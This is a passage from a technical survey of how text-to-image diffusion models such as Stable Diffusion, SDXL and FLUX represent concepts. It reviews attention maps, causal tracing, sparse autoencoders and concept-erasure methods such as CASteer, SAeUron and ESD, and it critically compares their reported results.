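| DAAM on Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.62 | 45.01 | – |
| DAAM on SDXL | 64.56 | 55.95 | 10.97 |
| FLUX cross-attention | 59.90 | 54.77 | 27.04 |
| DINO attention | 69.44 | 64.33 | – |
| ConceptAttention on FLUX | 71.04 | 76.45 | 51.39 |

The comparison with FLUX's own cross-attention is the most informative, because both methods use the same generator. The concept tokens also need to exchange information with one another, since the ImageNet score fell from 71.04 to 61.96 when they could not. DAAM scored lower here than in its original test, but the two scores are not directly comparable because that test used generated pictures and this one uses photographs.

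These maps have the same limitation as a probe, since high scores don't show that FLUX uses the information to draw the objects. ConceptAttention is even designed so that the concept tokens can't affect the picture.

### Subtracting a concept from the attention output

*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) intervened on the cross-attention outputs. It found directions, as usual, by subtracting average activations for paired prompts with and without a concept, but it computed a separate direction for each cross-attention layer and denoising step. Scaling each direction to length 1 gives a steering vector s. It used 50 pairs of prompts for a concrete concept such as Snoopy and 210 for an abstract one such as nudity.

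During generation, CASteer estimates how much of the concept a patch's activation a contains from the dot product s·a, and subtracts the vector in proportion:

a′ = a − β · max(s·a, 0) · s

With β = 1, this removes the component along s. Gaintseva and colleagues used β = 2, which reverses it. For example, if β = 2, a = (3, 4) and s = (1, 0), the dot product is 3 and the result is (3, 4) − 6 · (1, 0) = (−3, 4). Both vectors have length 5. The max function leaves a patch unchanged if its dot product is negative.

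The dot products also form a map. In one layer of SDXL at the first denoising step, they were high in the patches that later showed Snoopy, and low everywhere in pictures of Pikachu or a dog. In this case, the researchers could both see where the concept was and change it.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the language model GPT-4o recognised Van Gogh's style in 95% of the ordinary pictures and 25% of the steered ones. GPT-4o's accuracy on other famous artists fell from 95% to 86%. For the contemporary artist Kelly McKernan, recognition fell from 80% to 5%, and accuracy on other modern artists fell from 83% to 81%. On prompts meant to provoke unsafe pictures, a detector found 646 exposed body parts without steering and 7 with it. Steering against seven kinds of inappropriate content at once was much less effective, reducing the share of such pictures from 48.9% to 25.6%.

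These results show that changing the cross-attention outputs can change the concept. Because CASteer steers every cross-attention layer, they don't show which layer is important. Separately, to judge what the steering vectors represent, CASteer replaced the outputs of these layers with the vectors and generated pictures from the placeholder prompt "X", which left the vectors as the only source of information about the subject.

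The method can also affect concepts other than the target. *MidSteer* (2026) used CASteer to turn horses into motorcycles in SDXL. This worked on prompts for horses but failed on prompts for motorcycles. It also failed to preserve cows, and altered dogs more than other methods did. A reflection without the max function could explain the problem with motorcycles. It turns (3, 4) into (−3, 4) and (−3, 4) into (3, 4), so a vector that changes horses into motorcycles would also change motorcycles into horses. *EquiSteer* (2026) adapts the steering vectors to reduce bias in generated pictures.

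### Causal tracing in Stable Diffusion

Causal tracing tests one component at a time. The technique comes from language models, where researchers had used it to find the layers that hold facts. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it to Stable Diffusion. For a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", the test has three runs:

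1. In the clean run, the model draws the picture normally, and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh", and the style disappears.
3. In the restored run, they keep the corrupted prompt but copy the clean activations of a single layer into the model at every denoising step.

Basu and colleagues call the layer causal if the style returns in the third run. They measured this with the CLIP score between the picture and the original caption, and set the threshold for success using human ratings of a small set of pictures. They traced objects, styles, colours and actions through the 70 layers of the U-Net and through the text encoder.

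In the U-Net, the causal layers were spread out and differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer, in which image positions exchange information, restored style but not objects, colours or actions. A cross-attention layer in the middle of the network restored actions but not the other attributes. Most cross-attention layers restored nothing, which is surprising because the prompt enters the U-Net through these layers.

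The result was much simpler in the text encoder. For all four attributes, only the first self-attention layer restored the concept, at the last word of the subject. Basu and colleagues then edited this layer's weights with a method that takes less than a second. The edit removed styles and objects, and could update outdated facts, such as who was president of the United States. Applying the same edit to the encoder's later self-attention layers had little effect.

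The researchers interpret the U-Net results as showing where knowledge is stored, but the test can't distinguish layers that store knowledge from layers that only pass it along. By the middle steps of the clean run, the half-finished picture already contains Van Gogh's brushwork, so the activations of any layer that processes the picture will reflect it. Copying them could restore the style even if another layer had introduced it. When the researchers added noise to the whole prompt, copying activations at some layers still restored something close to the original picture. This fits the idea that the copied activations carry the picture itself.

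The spread of the causal layers also depends on the model. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) found that causal tracing worked on early versions of Stable Diffusion but less well on SDXL and DeepFloyd. It introduced another method for locating knowledge in the U-Net and traced some styles to a small set of neurons.

### Finding the blocks in a diffusion transformer

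For diffusion transformers, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, combined an attention measure with an intervention. An attention weight alone can be misleading, because a word with a high weight has little effect if the vector it sends is short. They therefore measured the length of what each word j adds to each image patch i, summed over the heads h:

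contribution = ‖Σₕ attentionₕ(i, j) · vₕ(j) · Wₕ‖

Here v is the word's value vector and W is the matrix that converts it into the layer's output. With one head, a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, less than the 0.4 contributed by a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2.

The researchers averaged this measure over many prompts for a concept and ranked the model's blocks. They then tested the highest-ranked blocks by giving them a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert", while the other blocks kept the original, "the Batman walking through a desert". If Batman disappeared from the image, the selected blocks were needed to draw him.

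Most concepts were concentrated in a narrow group of SANA's 10 blocks but were more spread out across PixArt-α's 28. In FLUX, the neutral prompt removed copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities more effectively than animals. In PixArt-α, replacing the prompt in four blocks was enough to remove the styles of about 80% of the artists tested. Picasso's style typically required six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's about twelve. These counts depend on the researchers' threshold for recognising a style. In a separate comparison with six blocks, the average style similarity fell only from 0.848 to 0.778.

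The two studies' findings differ on the role of cross-attention and on how widely a concept is distributed across a model. Basu and colleagues found few important cross-attention layers in the U-Net and concluded that knowledge is distributed over many other components. Zarei and colleagues found that withholding a concept's words from a few blocks often removed the concept. The studies used different architectures and different tests. Restoring a layer tests whether it is sufficient to bring a concept back, while giving the layer a neutral prompt tests whether it is necessary. If ten cross-attention layers each contribute a little of a style, restoring one won't bring the style back, but removing several may destroy it. Zarei and colleagues also ranked blocks only by their attention to the prompt, so they couldn't have found knowledge that this measure misses.

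The later study is better evidence about the paths by which a named concept reaches the image in current transformers. It covered only the denoiser, so it doesn't overturn the finding about Stable Diffusion's text encoder.

### Weights that promote or suppress a concept

A layer contains a large number of weights, and they need not all have the same effect on a concept. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2025), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, estimated the effect of each weight separately. Let J measure how strongly the model generates a concept. Setting each weight wᵢ to zero in turn and measuring J again would take far too long, so they used a linear approximation:

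score of wᵢ = wᵢ · ∂J/∂wᵢ

The derivative gives the rate at which J changes with the weight, so multiplying it by wᵢ estimates how much J would fall if the weight were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a derivative of 2 has a score of 1, so removing it should lower J by about 1. A weight of −0.2 with a derivative of 3 has a score of −0.6, so removing it should raise J by about 0.6. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores for all weights.

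Nguyen and colleagues erase a concept by setting the weights with the highest scores to zero. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this reduced a classifier's accuracy on pictures of churches from 76.2% to 1.6%, and on French horns from 98.6% to 4.4%. They present this as support for the hypothesis that a concept depends on a small number of weights, and that removing them leaves other concepts unaffected. The second half is too strong, because accuracy on the other classes also fell, from 78.4% to 73.5% after the model lost churches and from 77.4% to 63.7% after it lost garbage trucks.

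Removing the weights with the most negative scores, which suppress a concept, makes the concept more likely to appear. Earlier localisation studies looked only for components that promote a concept. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a malicious user could exploit the suppressing weights to strengthen harmful content.

A small set of important weights can be scattered over many layers, so these results are compatible with causal layers spread throughout the U-Net. But the scores don't measure interactions between weights. If either of two weights is enough to preserve a concept, each may have a low score even though removing both would erase the concept.

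### Tracing a concept to training images

A concept in the model's weights must have come from its training data. In *Concept-TRAK*, Park, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for the training images that contributed to a particular concept. Older methods find the training images that influenced an entire generated picture. For a pencil drawing of Pikachu, they tend to return other pencil drawings, whereas the character's owner would want the images of Pikachu.

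The exact test would be to retrain the model without each image in turn, which is far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the result from derivatives instead:

influence of image i = g_cᵀ · H⁻¹ · gᵢ

The vector gᵢ describes how training image i pushes the model's weights, and g_c describes how the weights should move to strengthen the concept. The matrix H adjusts for how sensitive the training loss is to different combinations of weights. If this adjustment makes no difference and g_c is (1, 0), an image with gᵢ = (0.9, 0.1) has an influence of 0.9, and one with (0.1, 0.9) has 0.1. A real model has too many weights for this calculation, so the method first compresses the vectors with a random projection.

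To isolate Pikachu from the pencil style, Park and colleagues subtracted the noise prediction for "pencil drawing" from the one for "pencil drawing of Pikachu". They derived g_c from the weight change that would push the model further in the direction of this difference. Concept Sliders use a similar difference to train an adapter. For each training image, Park and colleagues computed gᵢ from a loss that pulls the model's estimate of the finished picture towards that image, because the usual noise-prediction loss gave less stable results.

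The method can search for training images that influenced how the model draws dogs in general, or for those that influenced the dog in one particular picture. For a generated dog that looked like a bulldog, the second search returned bulldogs. Park and colleagues report clear improvements over earlier methods on synthetic images, CelebA-HQ faces and a benchmark that tests whether a method can retrieve the right training examples. But the influence scores only estimate the effect of retraining without an image, so a high score doesn't prove that the model would then draw a worse Pikachu.

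### Whether to edit where the concept is

Tests that locate a concept in a model may not show where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined this in language models by comparing each layer's causal-tracing result with the success of an edit there. Nguyen and colleagues, summarising the paper, write that edits to layers that tracing had not identified could also change the stored facts. They conclude that causal analysis and model editing may answer different questions.

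Evidence from image generators is mixed on whether tracing shows where to edit. In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, the edit by Basu and colleagues worked in the layer that tracing had identified and failed in the others. In the U-Net, Gaintseva and colleagues removed concepts by steering the outputs of cross-attention layers, although tracing had found few of these layers important. Their method changes all of the cross-attention layers together, while tracing restores one at a time, so tracing can miss an effective place to edit.

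Zarei and colleagues compared their attention ranking with a direct search. In PixArt-α, they tried every group of six consecutive blocks and measured how much giving each group a neutral prompt reduced an artist's style. The best group lowered the style similarity by 0.081, compared with 0.070 for the six blocks that the ranking had chosen. The ranking was nearly as effective and about 28 times faster. The search may also have missed the best location, since it considered only consecutive blocks.

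They also retrained five of the 28 blocks to remove each of 30 artists' styles. This erased the styles about as well as retraining the whole model, preserved related styles better, ran 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory. Much of the benefit could come from changing fewer weights. To show that the location matters, the researchers would also have to retrain five blocks ranked as unimportant.

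A concept bottleneck removes the need to search for a concept's location, because its designers choose the location before training. But information can bypass the bottleneck, as it can bypass the blocks that a localisation method selects. In both cases, a developer editing a concept still has to test the edit, including its effect on other concepts.

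## Decomposing a model's activity into concepts

Decomposition methods rewrite one of the model's vectors as a sum of simpler parts, in the hope that people can name each part. Unlike attention maps and causal tests, these methods don't require a researcher to choose a concept first, so some of the parts may be concepts that nobody thought to look for.

Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023) used ordinary words as the parts in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*. Their method, Conceptor, first has Stable Diffusion generate pictures of a concept, for example from the prompt "a photo of a president". A small network f then gives each word vector wᵢ in the text encoder's vocabulary a weight, and the weighted sum takes the place of "president" in the prompt:

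w* = Σ f(wᵢ) · wᵢ

The diffusion model stays frozen, and training adjusts only f to reduce the error in predicting the noise added to the generated pictures. A second loss, 1 − cos(w*, w_top), compares the full sum with the sum over only the words with the largest weights, which pushes f towards a short list of words.

For "president", the names "Obama" and "Biden" dominated the sum, which suggests that the model draws a generic president partly by blending particular people. The listed words can stand in for a concept, but they may not be the ones the model combines internally. The vocabulary contains far more words than each vector has numbers, so many different mixtures add up to the same vector. Conceptor also works on the input to the text encoder and doesn't examine the denoiser's activations.

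### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns its own vocabulary for a layer's activations instead of borrowing words. It is a small network that researchers train on activations saved from a frozen model. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of numbers z, most of which are zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = S(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

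Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, called a feature, and zᵢ is how active feature i is. The dictionary has many more features than the activation has numbers. *CASL*, for example, uses a dictionary of 65,536 features for activations of 512 numbers.

The function S and the loss keep z sparse. In the oldest version, S replaces negative values with zero, and training minimises

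L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second adds up the absolute values of the numbers in z, so every active feature increases the loss. The TopK version has no penalty, and S keeps only the K largest values. In JumpReLU, S sets everything below a learned threshold to zero. None of these losses refers to concepts. The method relies on the assumption that a few recurring causes produce most activations, and that people will recognise those causes.

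Suppose an activation is x = (1.3, 1.6) and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions and no offsets, the three scores are 1.3, 1.6 and 2.06. With K = 1, the encoder keeps only the largest score, so z = (0, 0, 2.06). From this one score, the decoder reconstructs the activation as 2.06 · (0.6, 0.8) ≈ (1.24, 1.65), with a squared error of about 0.006.

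To name the third feature, researchers collect the images or image patches in which it is most active, and a person or a vision-language model describes what they have in common. If they all show snow, the feature is named "snow". The name is a hypothesis, and it can be wrong because visual attributes often change together. *CASL* points out that a smile comes with changes in the cheeks, eyes and face shape, so a feature's strong activity on smiling faces may reflect any of these.

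A researcher can test the feature's name by changing its value. To remove snow, they could set the value from 2.06 to zero and pass the decoder's output, (0, 0), to the rest of the model, but this would also discard the remainder that the autoencoder did not capture. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, instead subtracts only the feature's contribution, which in the example leaves (1.3, 1.6) − (1.24, 1.65) = (0.06, −0.05). Doubling the feature would add the same contribution and give (2.54, 3.25). If a feature is inactive, a researcher can add its direction at a chosen strength, which is ordinary linear steering with a direction from the dictionary.

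### Features in SDXL-Turbo

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues brought sparse autoencoders to Stable Diffusion in a study first released in 2024. They chose SDXL-Turbo, which can generate a picture in a single step, so each image position has only one activation per layer to explain. They trained the autoencoders on the difference between the output and input of four U-Net blocks, so the features describe what each block adds to the picture.

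The blocks appear to have different functions. According to the summary in *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a block in the shrinking half of the U-Net controls the overall composition, and the middle block handles low-level semantics. Of two blocks in the enlarging half, one adds structural details and the other refines colour and style. These descriptions are loose, since Xiahou and colleagues found that features for nudity were strongly active in the "composition" block, and Baker got the best results for objects such as birds and horses in that same block.

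Causal tracing had found few cross-attention layers that could restore a concept by themselves. The two results are compatible because each of these blocks is a stack of transformer layers that includes self-attention, and the whole block can contribute a concept that no single layer restores.

### Features over the course of denoising

Most diffusion models generate an image over dozens of steps, and a feature's role may change between them. Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each step they studied. Before the first denoising step was complete, the positions of the active concept features already predicted the final picture's composition surprisingly well. Their interventions at early steps could also rearrange the composition, so the relationship is causal.

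Separate dictionaries make it hard to follow one concept through time, because feature 12 at one step has no fixed relation to feature 12 at the next. Yeung and colleagues therefore trained a single autoencoder on whole sequences of activations from the middle of Stable Diffusion 1.5, sampled at six of the 50 steps. Neighbouring steps are similar, so a dictionary trained on the raw sequence would devote much of its capacity to content that simply persists. To avoid this, they fitted a linear prediction of each activation from the one before it and kept the first activation plus the errors of the later predictions:

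rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢ · aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

If the prediction for a step is (2, 1) and the real activation is (2, 3), the autoencoder receives the difference, (0, 2). In the resulting dictionary, 64% of the features had most of their effect at a single transition between steps, compared with 4% in a dictionary trained on the raw sequences.

Yeung and colleagues then tested whether the features indicate when a change happens during generation. For 290 pairs of prompts, such as "cat" and "tiger", they switched from one prompt to the other at one of four points, and trained a linear classifier to identify which point from the features. It was right 45% of the time, against 31% with the raw-sequence dictionary and 25% by chance. Part of this signal is trivial, because an earlier switch changes the picture more. After they controlled for the size of the change, accuracy rose to 54% with the new dictionary and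 fell to 27% with the raw-sequence one.

For timing alone, separate dictionaries at each step did better, at 63%, because which dictionary responds already reveals the timing. With only the five most informative features, the two designs were about equal. The new dictionary also reproduced the original activations less accurately, explaining 47% of their variance compared with 58% for the raw-sequence dictionary. Yeung and colleagues say their analysis shows when and where a feature changes but does not establish its meaning or causal role.

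### Searching a dictionary by text

A user can't easily find the feature for a red dress in a dictionary of tens of thousands of unnamed features. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made such dictionaries searchable without naming every feature. For each feature, they collected the 64 image patches that activate it most, each from a different picture. They converted the patches into vectors with SigLIP 2, a network similar to CLIP, and averaged the vectors, giving more weight to patches that activate the feature more strongly. A text query retrieves the feature whose average vector is closest to the query's own.

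A search for "red dress" may retrieve a feature for dresses in general, so the researchers also searched with the difference between the vectors for "red dress" and "dress", which should isolate the colour. They added the retrieved feature's direction to the activations within the object's outline, varying the strength while keeping the prompt and starting noise the same.

The test covered 1,000 cases on three diffusion transformers, with changes to an object's colour, material, texture, local appearance or state. For comparison, the researchers computed a dense direction for each case, which isn't restricted to dictionary features. To get it, they generated a second picture from a prompt that asked for the change and subtracted the first picture's activations from the second's. The table gives the average gain in similarity between the edited region and the query, multiplied by 1,000. The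 last two columns are averages over 15 dictionaries.

| Generator | Dense direction | Best dictionary | Direct search | Search by difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 38.8 | 33.4 | 21.8 | 30.6 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 29.0 | 22.6 | 17.9 | 19.9 |
| SANA | 34.8 | 30.0 | 19.8 | 28.4 |

A single feature from the best dictionary achieved between 78% and 86% of the dense direction's gain, without access to a picture of the desired result. The comparison somewhat favours the features, because SigLIP 2 both selects the feature and scores the edited picture but is not used to compute the dense direction. For both methods, the researchers chose the strength separately in each case to maximise the reported score.

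With search by difference, every dictionary changed the object's surroundings more than the dense direction did on SANA-Sprint and SANA, but less on Nitro-1-PixArt. In one example, doubling the strength brought no further gain in the target region but nearly doubled the change outside it.

### From discovered features to named ones

The studies so far train a dictionary first and look for meanings afterwards. *CASL* adds labels in between. It trains a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle of the U-Net, freezes it, and then learns a linear map from the features to an edit of the activation:

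Δh = W_Δ · z + b_Δ

Training uses 1,000 real images per concept. For "smiling", it rewards edits that move the picture in CLIP's direction for a smile and penalises other changes. *CASL* then selects the features with the largest weights in W_Δ as the concept's features. To test them, it scales them, passes them through W_Δ and adds the result to the activation.

The measure of success is the Editing Precision Ratio. Classifiers score the target attribute and a list of other attributes before and after the edit, and

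EPR = average change in the target's score / average change in the other scores

All changes count as absolute values. If an edit shifts the smile score by 4 points and the other scores by 1 point on average, the ratio is 4. Unlike steerability, the ratio penalizes off-target changes. However, an edit that shifts the scores by 0.04 and 0.01 also gets a 4, although nobody would see it, and removing a smile counts as much as adding one.

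On faces, editing with a single feature gave the highest ratio for all five attributes reported. For smiling it was 4.47, against 3.20 for Asyrp's edits in h-space and 0.95 for Concept Sliders. The margins for the other attributes were much smaller, for example 1.06 against 1.04 for a big nose. Each figure comes from 32 images and the spread is large, 2.3 for smiling, so most of the rankings are uncertain. For "young", single-feature editing had a face similarity of 0.39, well below the 0.65 of Concept Sliders, although *CASL* claims to preserve identity better than the alternatives.

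These edits are also difficult to attribute to the sparse features, because the direction added to the activation comes from W_Δ, which was trained to produce the desired change, and not from the autoencoder's decoder. When one feature is selected, it determines only where and how strongly that direction is applied. A good edit therefore shows that the feature helps control a "smiling" edit, but doesn't establish that the feature's own decoder direction means "smiling".

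El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, name the concepts before training. They give each concept on a list, such as blond hair, a boat or a coffee cup, its own block of ten numbers. In a prompt's code, a concept's block is zero if the prompt lacks that concept, and otherwise holds the same values for every prompt that includes it. They train these values together with a decoder that rebuilds the prompt's vectors in Stable Diffusion 3.5. No encoder or sparsity penalty is necessary, because the prompt already determines which blocks are zero.

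A user changes dark hair to blond by clearing one block, filling in the other and decoding the result. Training on about 1,500 prompts took 12 minutes. El Harzli and colleagues left some combinations out of the training prompts, such as blond hair with blue eyes in particular scenes, then produced them by swapping blocks. They inspected just over 50 pictures and all had the right hair colour, but they warn that hair colour may be an easy case and that the swap sometimes alters other things.

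The design resembles a concept bottleneck without an unknown channel. This works here because the researchers wrote every prompt from the same list of concepts, but the design would lose anything in a prompt that isn't on the list. It also decomposes the text's representation rather than the denoiser's activity, so it doesn't explain how the model draws blond hair. A user could make the same change by replacing one word in the prompt, so the recombination of concepts is the more interesting result.

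### Removing a concept through its features

If a few features carry a concept, switching them off should remove it. Cywiński and Deja (2025) developed this idea in *SAeUron*, which runs a sparse autoencoder inside the U-Net during generation. It first scores every feature by how much more of the total activity it accounts for on pictures of the concept c than on other pictures:

score of i = μᵢ(c) / Σⱼ μⱼ(c) − μᵢ(other) / Σⱼ μⱼ(other)

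Here μᵢ is the average activity of feature i. A feature that accounts for 12% of the activity on churches and 2% on everything else scores 0.10. The method multiplies the top-scoring features by a negative number, which pushes the picture away from the concept instead of leaving it out. A search over generated images sets how many features to multiply and by how much.

Baker tested *SAeUron* on SDXL-Turbo with 20 kinds of object in 50 artistic styles. It removed the object from 93.7% of the pictures, according to a classifier, and left other objects recognisable in 98.3% of the pictures of them. Baker's own method, ESSI, uses segmentation masks to compare activations inside and outside the object, then picks the smallest set of features that lets a linear classifier tell the two apart. It removed 82.7% of the objects and preserved 99.5% of the others. Selecting the features took roughly 9,000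 times less computation than *SAeUron*'s search, but reaching 82.7% also required a computationally heavy search for the right edit strength. *CASL* did little better than no edit, which Baker attributes partly to the move from facial attributes to a wide range of objects.

Xiahou and colleagues wanted to avoid running an autoencoder during generation, which slowed SDXL-Turbo by 73% in their tests and which anyone with a copy of the model can simply take out. Their method, Concept Acupuncturist, uses the features only to work out what a block ought to produce:

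1. It applies much the same score as *SAeUron* to the published autoencoders for the four blocks studied by Surkov and colleagues, and selects the block with the highest-scoring feature.
2. It runs about 50 prompts for the concept and saves the block's inputs and outputs. It then multiplies the best feature by a negative factor, such as −8 for nudity, and less relevant features by proportionally smaller ones. A feature with half the best score gets −4.
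3. It decodes the altered features into corrected outputs and retrains the block to produce them. For prompts without the concept, the target is the block's original output.

The table shows the percentage of pictures generated by SDXL-Turbo in one step in which a classifier no longer found the concept. The averages are over the four concepts.

| Concept | Unedited model | *SAeUron* | Concept Acupuncturist |
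|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 7.4 | 13.8 | 94.2 |
| Van Gogh | 57.7 | 76.9 | 95.9 |
| Church | 1.6 | 50.0 | 84.4 |
| Parachute | 1.6 | 34.0 | 45.6 |
| Average | 17.1 | 43.7 | 80.0 |

The classifier missed Van Gogh's style in more than half of the unedited model's pictures (first column), so a large part of the 95.9% isn't due to erasure. The gains for nudity and churches are much clearer. With four generation steps, the average fell to 69.1% for Concept Acupuncturist and 22.9% for *SAeUron*, and adversarial prompts could still bring some of the nudity back.

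Baker's and Xiahou's results for *SAeUron* are hard to reconcile, since both come from the same model run with one step. The concepts, prompts and classifiers differed, and the tuning probably did too. Baker searched for the best settings for each object, using prompts in the same 50 styles as the test, and found that choosing the strength automatically lowered the success rate from 93.7% to 72.2%. Both researchers compared *SAeUron* with a method of their own, but Baker's figures for *SAeUron* are more persuasive because they put it ahead of Baker's own method.

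In Xiahou and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, *SAeUron* removed slightly more than Concept Acupuncturist (97.4% vs. 95.4%). But its FID was much worse (267 vs. 82), so ruined images may account for part of its success.

### When features and concepts don't match

The ideal dictionary would have one feature for each concept. Xiahou and colleagues found something close to this for nudity, which they removed in their example by suppressing a single feature. For churches, suppressing any one of the five most active features did not remove the church. In *CASL*, a linear classifier recognised a smile 67% of the time using the best single feature and 99% of the time using the best 16. With 16 features, classifiers reached only 82% for a big nose and 86% for youth, although the paper says all the classifiers exceeded 93%.

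A concept can therefore be split among many features, and a feature can combine several concepts. When Xiahou and colleagues suppressed nudity, the model sometimes left out the whole person. They attribute this to the strength of the suppression and the lack of a replacement such as "clothed", and milder settings did reduce the problem. But a feature that mixes nudity with human figures would produce the same result, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

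A larger dictionary can reconstruct activations more accurately, but it also offers more ways to divide up a concept. In *CASL*, going from 16 to 512 features per activation dimension reduced the reconstruction error from 0.093 to 0.006. Reconstruction can also be good when almost all the features are unused. One of the 150 autoencoders that Xu and colleagues trained explained 99.97% of the variance in the activations with only 1.5% of its features in use. A few features that reproduce what all the activations have in common could be enough for such a score.

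The dictionary also depends on how the autoencoder is trained, including its random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with different starting values on the same data from a language model, Llama 3 8B, and found that only about 30% of the features in a large dictionary recurred. If image models behave similarly, a feature such as "snow" may reflect one training run rather than the generator. Yeung and colleagues trained one autoencoder per design, so their comparison can't show how stable the features are. Xu and colleagues varied the training method and found that subtracting the average activation beforehand made 1.8 to 4.4 times as many features searchable for two of the three types of autoencoder. It also usually improved the edits.

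Editing a well-chosen set of features at one block may not be enough to control the picture. For one version of ESSI, Baker set the edit strength, where the allowed range permitted, so that a probe on the block's activations would miss the object in 95% of the patches where it had been visible. The object disappeared from only 67.6% of the finished pictures. Later blocks and the prompt can restore what the edit removes.

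### Simpler methods as rivals

In several comparisons, methods that need no dictionary did better than sparse features. Xu and colleagues got a better direction by subtracting one activation from another than from any single feature, on all three models. In the prompt-switching test by Yeung and colleagues, a classifier identified the moment of the switch 60% of the time using the change in raw activations, with the size of the change removed, and 54% of the time using sparse features. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for language models, also found sparse autoencoders uncompetitive with simpler methods, both for detecting concepts and for steering. Baker raises the possibility that individual activations are less mixed than researchers assume, in which case the dictionaries may be unnecessary.

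Some of these comparisons are uneven. The dense direction in *D-Scope* needs a picture of the desired result for every edit, while the dictionary can be reused for any number of later queries and comes with image patches that people can inspect before using a feature. Taking the difference between two activations also requires someone to name the concept first, so it can't reveal associations that nobody suspected. Finding those associations is the main reason to train a dictionary without labels.

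Supporters also argue that researchers have often picked the wrong features. Xu and colleagues cite work on language models by Arad and colleagues (2025), who distinguish features that respond to a concept from those that produce it when amplified. Xu and colleagues' own results fit this distinction. On SANA-Sprint, searching by difference instead of directly raised the average gain by 40% with the same dictionaries, so a good part of the earlier shortfall came from the choice of feature. But on Nitro-1-PixArt the improvement was only 11%, and the best dictionary still fell 22% short of the dense direction.

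## Erasing a concept by changing the model's weights

Suppressing sparse features during generation leaves the original model intact, so anyone with a copy can remove the extra network. Most research on concept erasure therefore changes the weights, so that the model people download no longer generates the target concept. Many of these methods need the concept's name and a rule for what the model should generate instead, and they differ mainly in that rule. They don't require finding the feature or layer that represents the concept.

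### Why developers want erasure

Complaints from artists prompted much of the early work. Users of Stable Diffusion found they could imitate living artists by adding "in the style of" and an artist's name to a prompt, and several artists sued the makers of the model. *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) adds trademarks, people's identities and privacy law as reasons to erase concepts. The EU's data protection regulation, for example, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Abusive imagery is another reason. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that EU rules will ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

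Some developers may already use these methods. Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026) write in *OBLIVIATE* that recent releases such as FLUX.2 already reflect research on concept erasure.

The alternatives to erasing a concept from a trained model are easy to bypass or expensive and incomplete. The first release of Stable Diffusion included a filter for unsafe images, but users could switch it off because the code was public. For version 2.0, the developers removed explicit images from the training data and retrained the model, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) tested versions 1.4 and 2.0 on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and still in 417 from version 2.0.

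Erasure also differs from machine unlearning, as *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) explains. Machine unlearning tries to undo the influence of particular training images, while concept erasure tries to stop the model from drawing something, whichever images it learned from. If the concept is an artist's style, those images may be unknown.

### Steering a copy away from the concept

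Gandikota and Materzyńska, who also worked on Concept Sliders, called their method Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). It starts from a formula for the pictures that the edited model should produce. The probability of a picture x should be proportional to

P(x) / P(c | x)^η

P(x) is the original model's probability of the picture, P(c | x) is the probability that the picture shows the concept c, and η sets the strength of the erasure. The same steps as for Concept Sliders, Bayes' rule and then the gradient of the logarithm, turn this into

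∇log P(x) − η · [∇log P(x | c) − ∇log P(x)]

Replacing each gradient with the noise prediction of a frozen copy of the model, marked with an asterisk, gives the training target:

ε_target = ε\*(xₜ) − η · [ε\*(xₜ, c) − ε\*(xₜ)]

The bracketed term is the same difference that guidance amplifies, but here it is subtracted. If the frozen copy predicts (0.2, 0.5) without a prompt and (0.6, 0.4) for "Van Gogh", the difference is (0.4, −0.1). With η = 1, subtracting this from the prediction without a prompt gives a target of (−0.2, 0.6).

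Each training update has three steps:

1. The copy being edited partly denoises an image from the prompt "Van Gogh".
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that half-finished image, with and without the prompt, and the program combines the two predictions into the target.
3. Training adjusts the edited copy so that its own prediction for "Van Gogh" moves closer to the target.

The procedure takes 1,000 updates, each on a single image, and needs no pictures from outside the model.

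Guidance strengthens the effect when someone uses the edited model. Suppose this model has learned the target exactly and its prediction without a prompt hasn't changed. Guidance at scale s then gives ε\*(xₜ) − s · η · [ε\*(xₜ, c) − ε\*(xₜ)], so at a scale of 7.5 the push away from Van Gogh is 7.5 times as strong as in the training target. The model therefore draws something that differs from his work, rather than responding to "Van Gogh" as it would to an unknown name.

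The result also depends on which weights the training changes. Gandikota and colleagues compared the model's activity for two similar pictures of cars. The cross-attention layers contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word "car", while the self-attention layers contributed in both cases. The ESD-x version of the method therefore retrains only the cross-attention layers, and removes Van Gogh's style mainly when his name is in the prompt. The ESD-u version retrains the other layers. It also removed parts of Van Gogh's style from pictures in many other artists' styles, which makes it a poor choice for erasing a single artist's style. The researchers recommend ESD-u for objects and nudity, which the model should not draw even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

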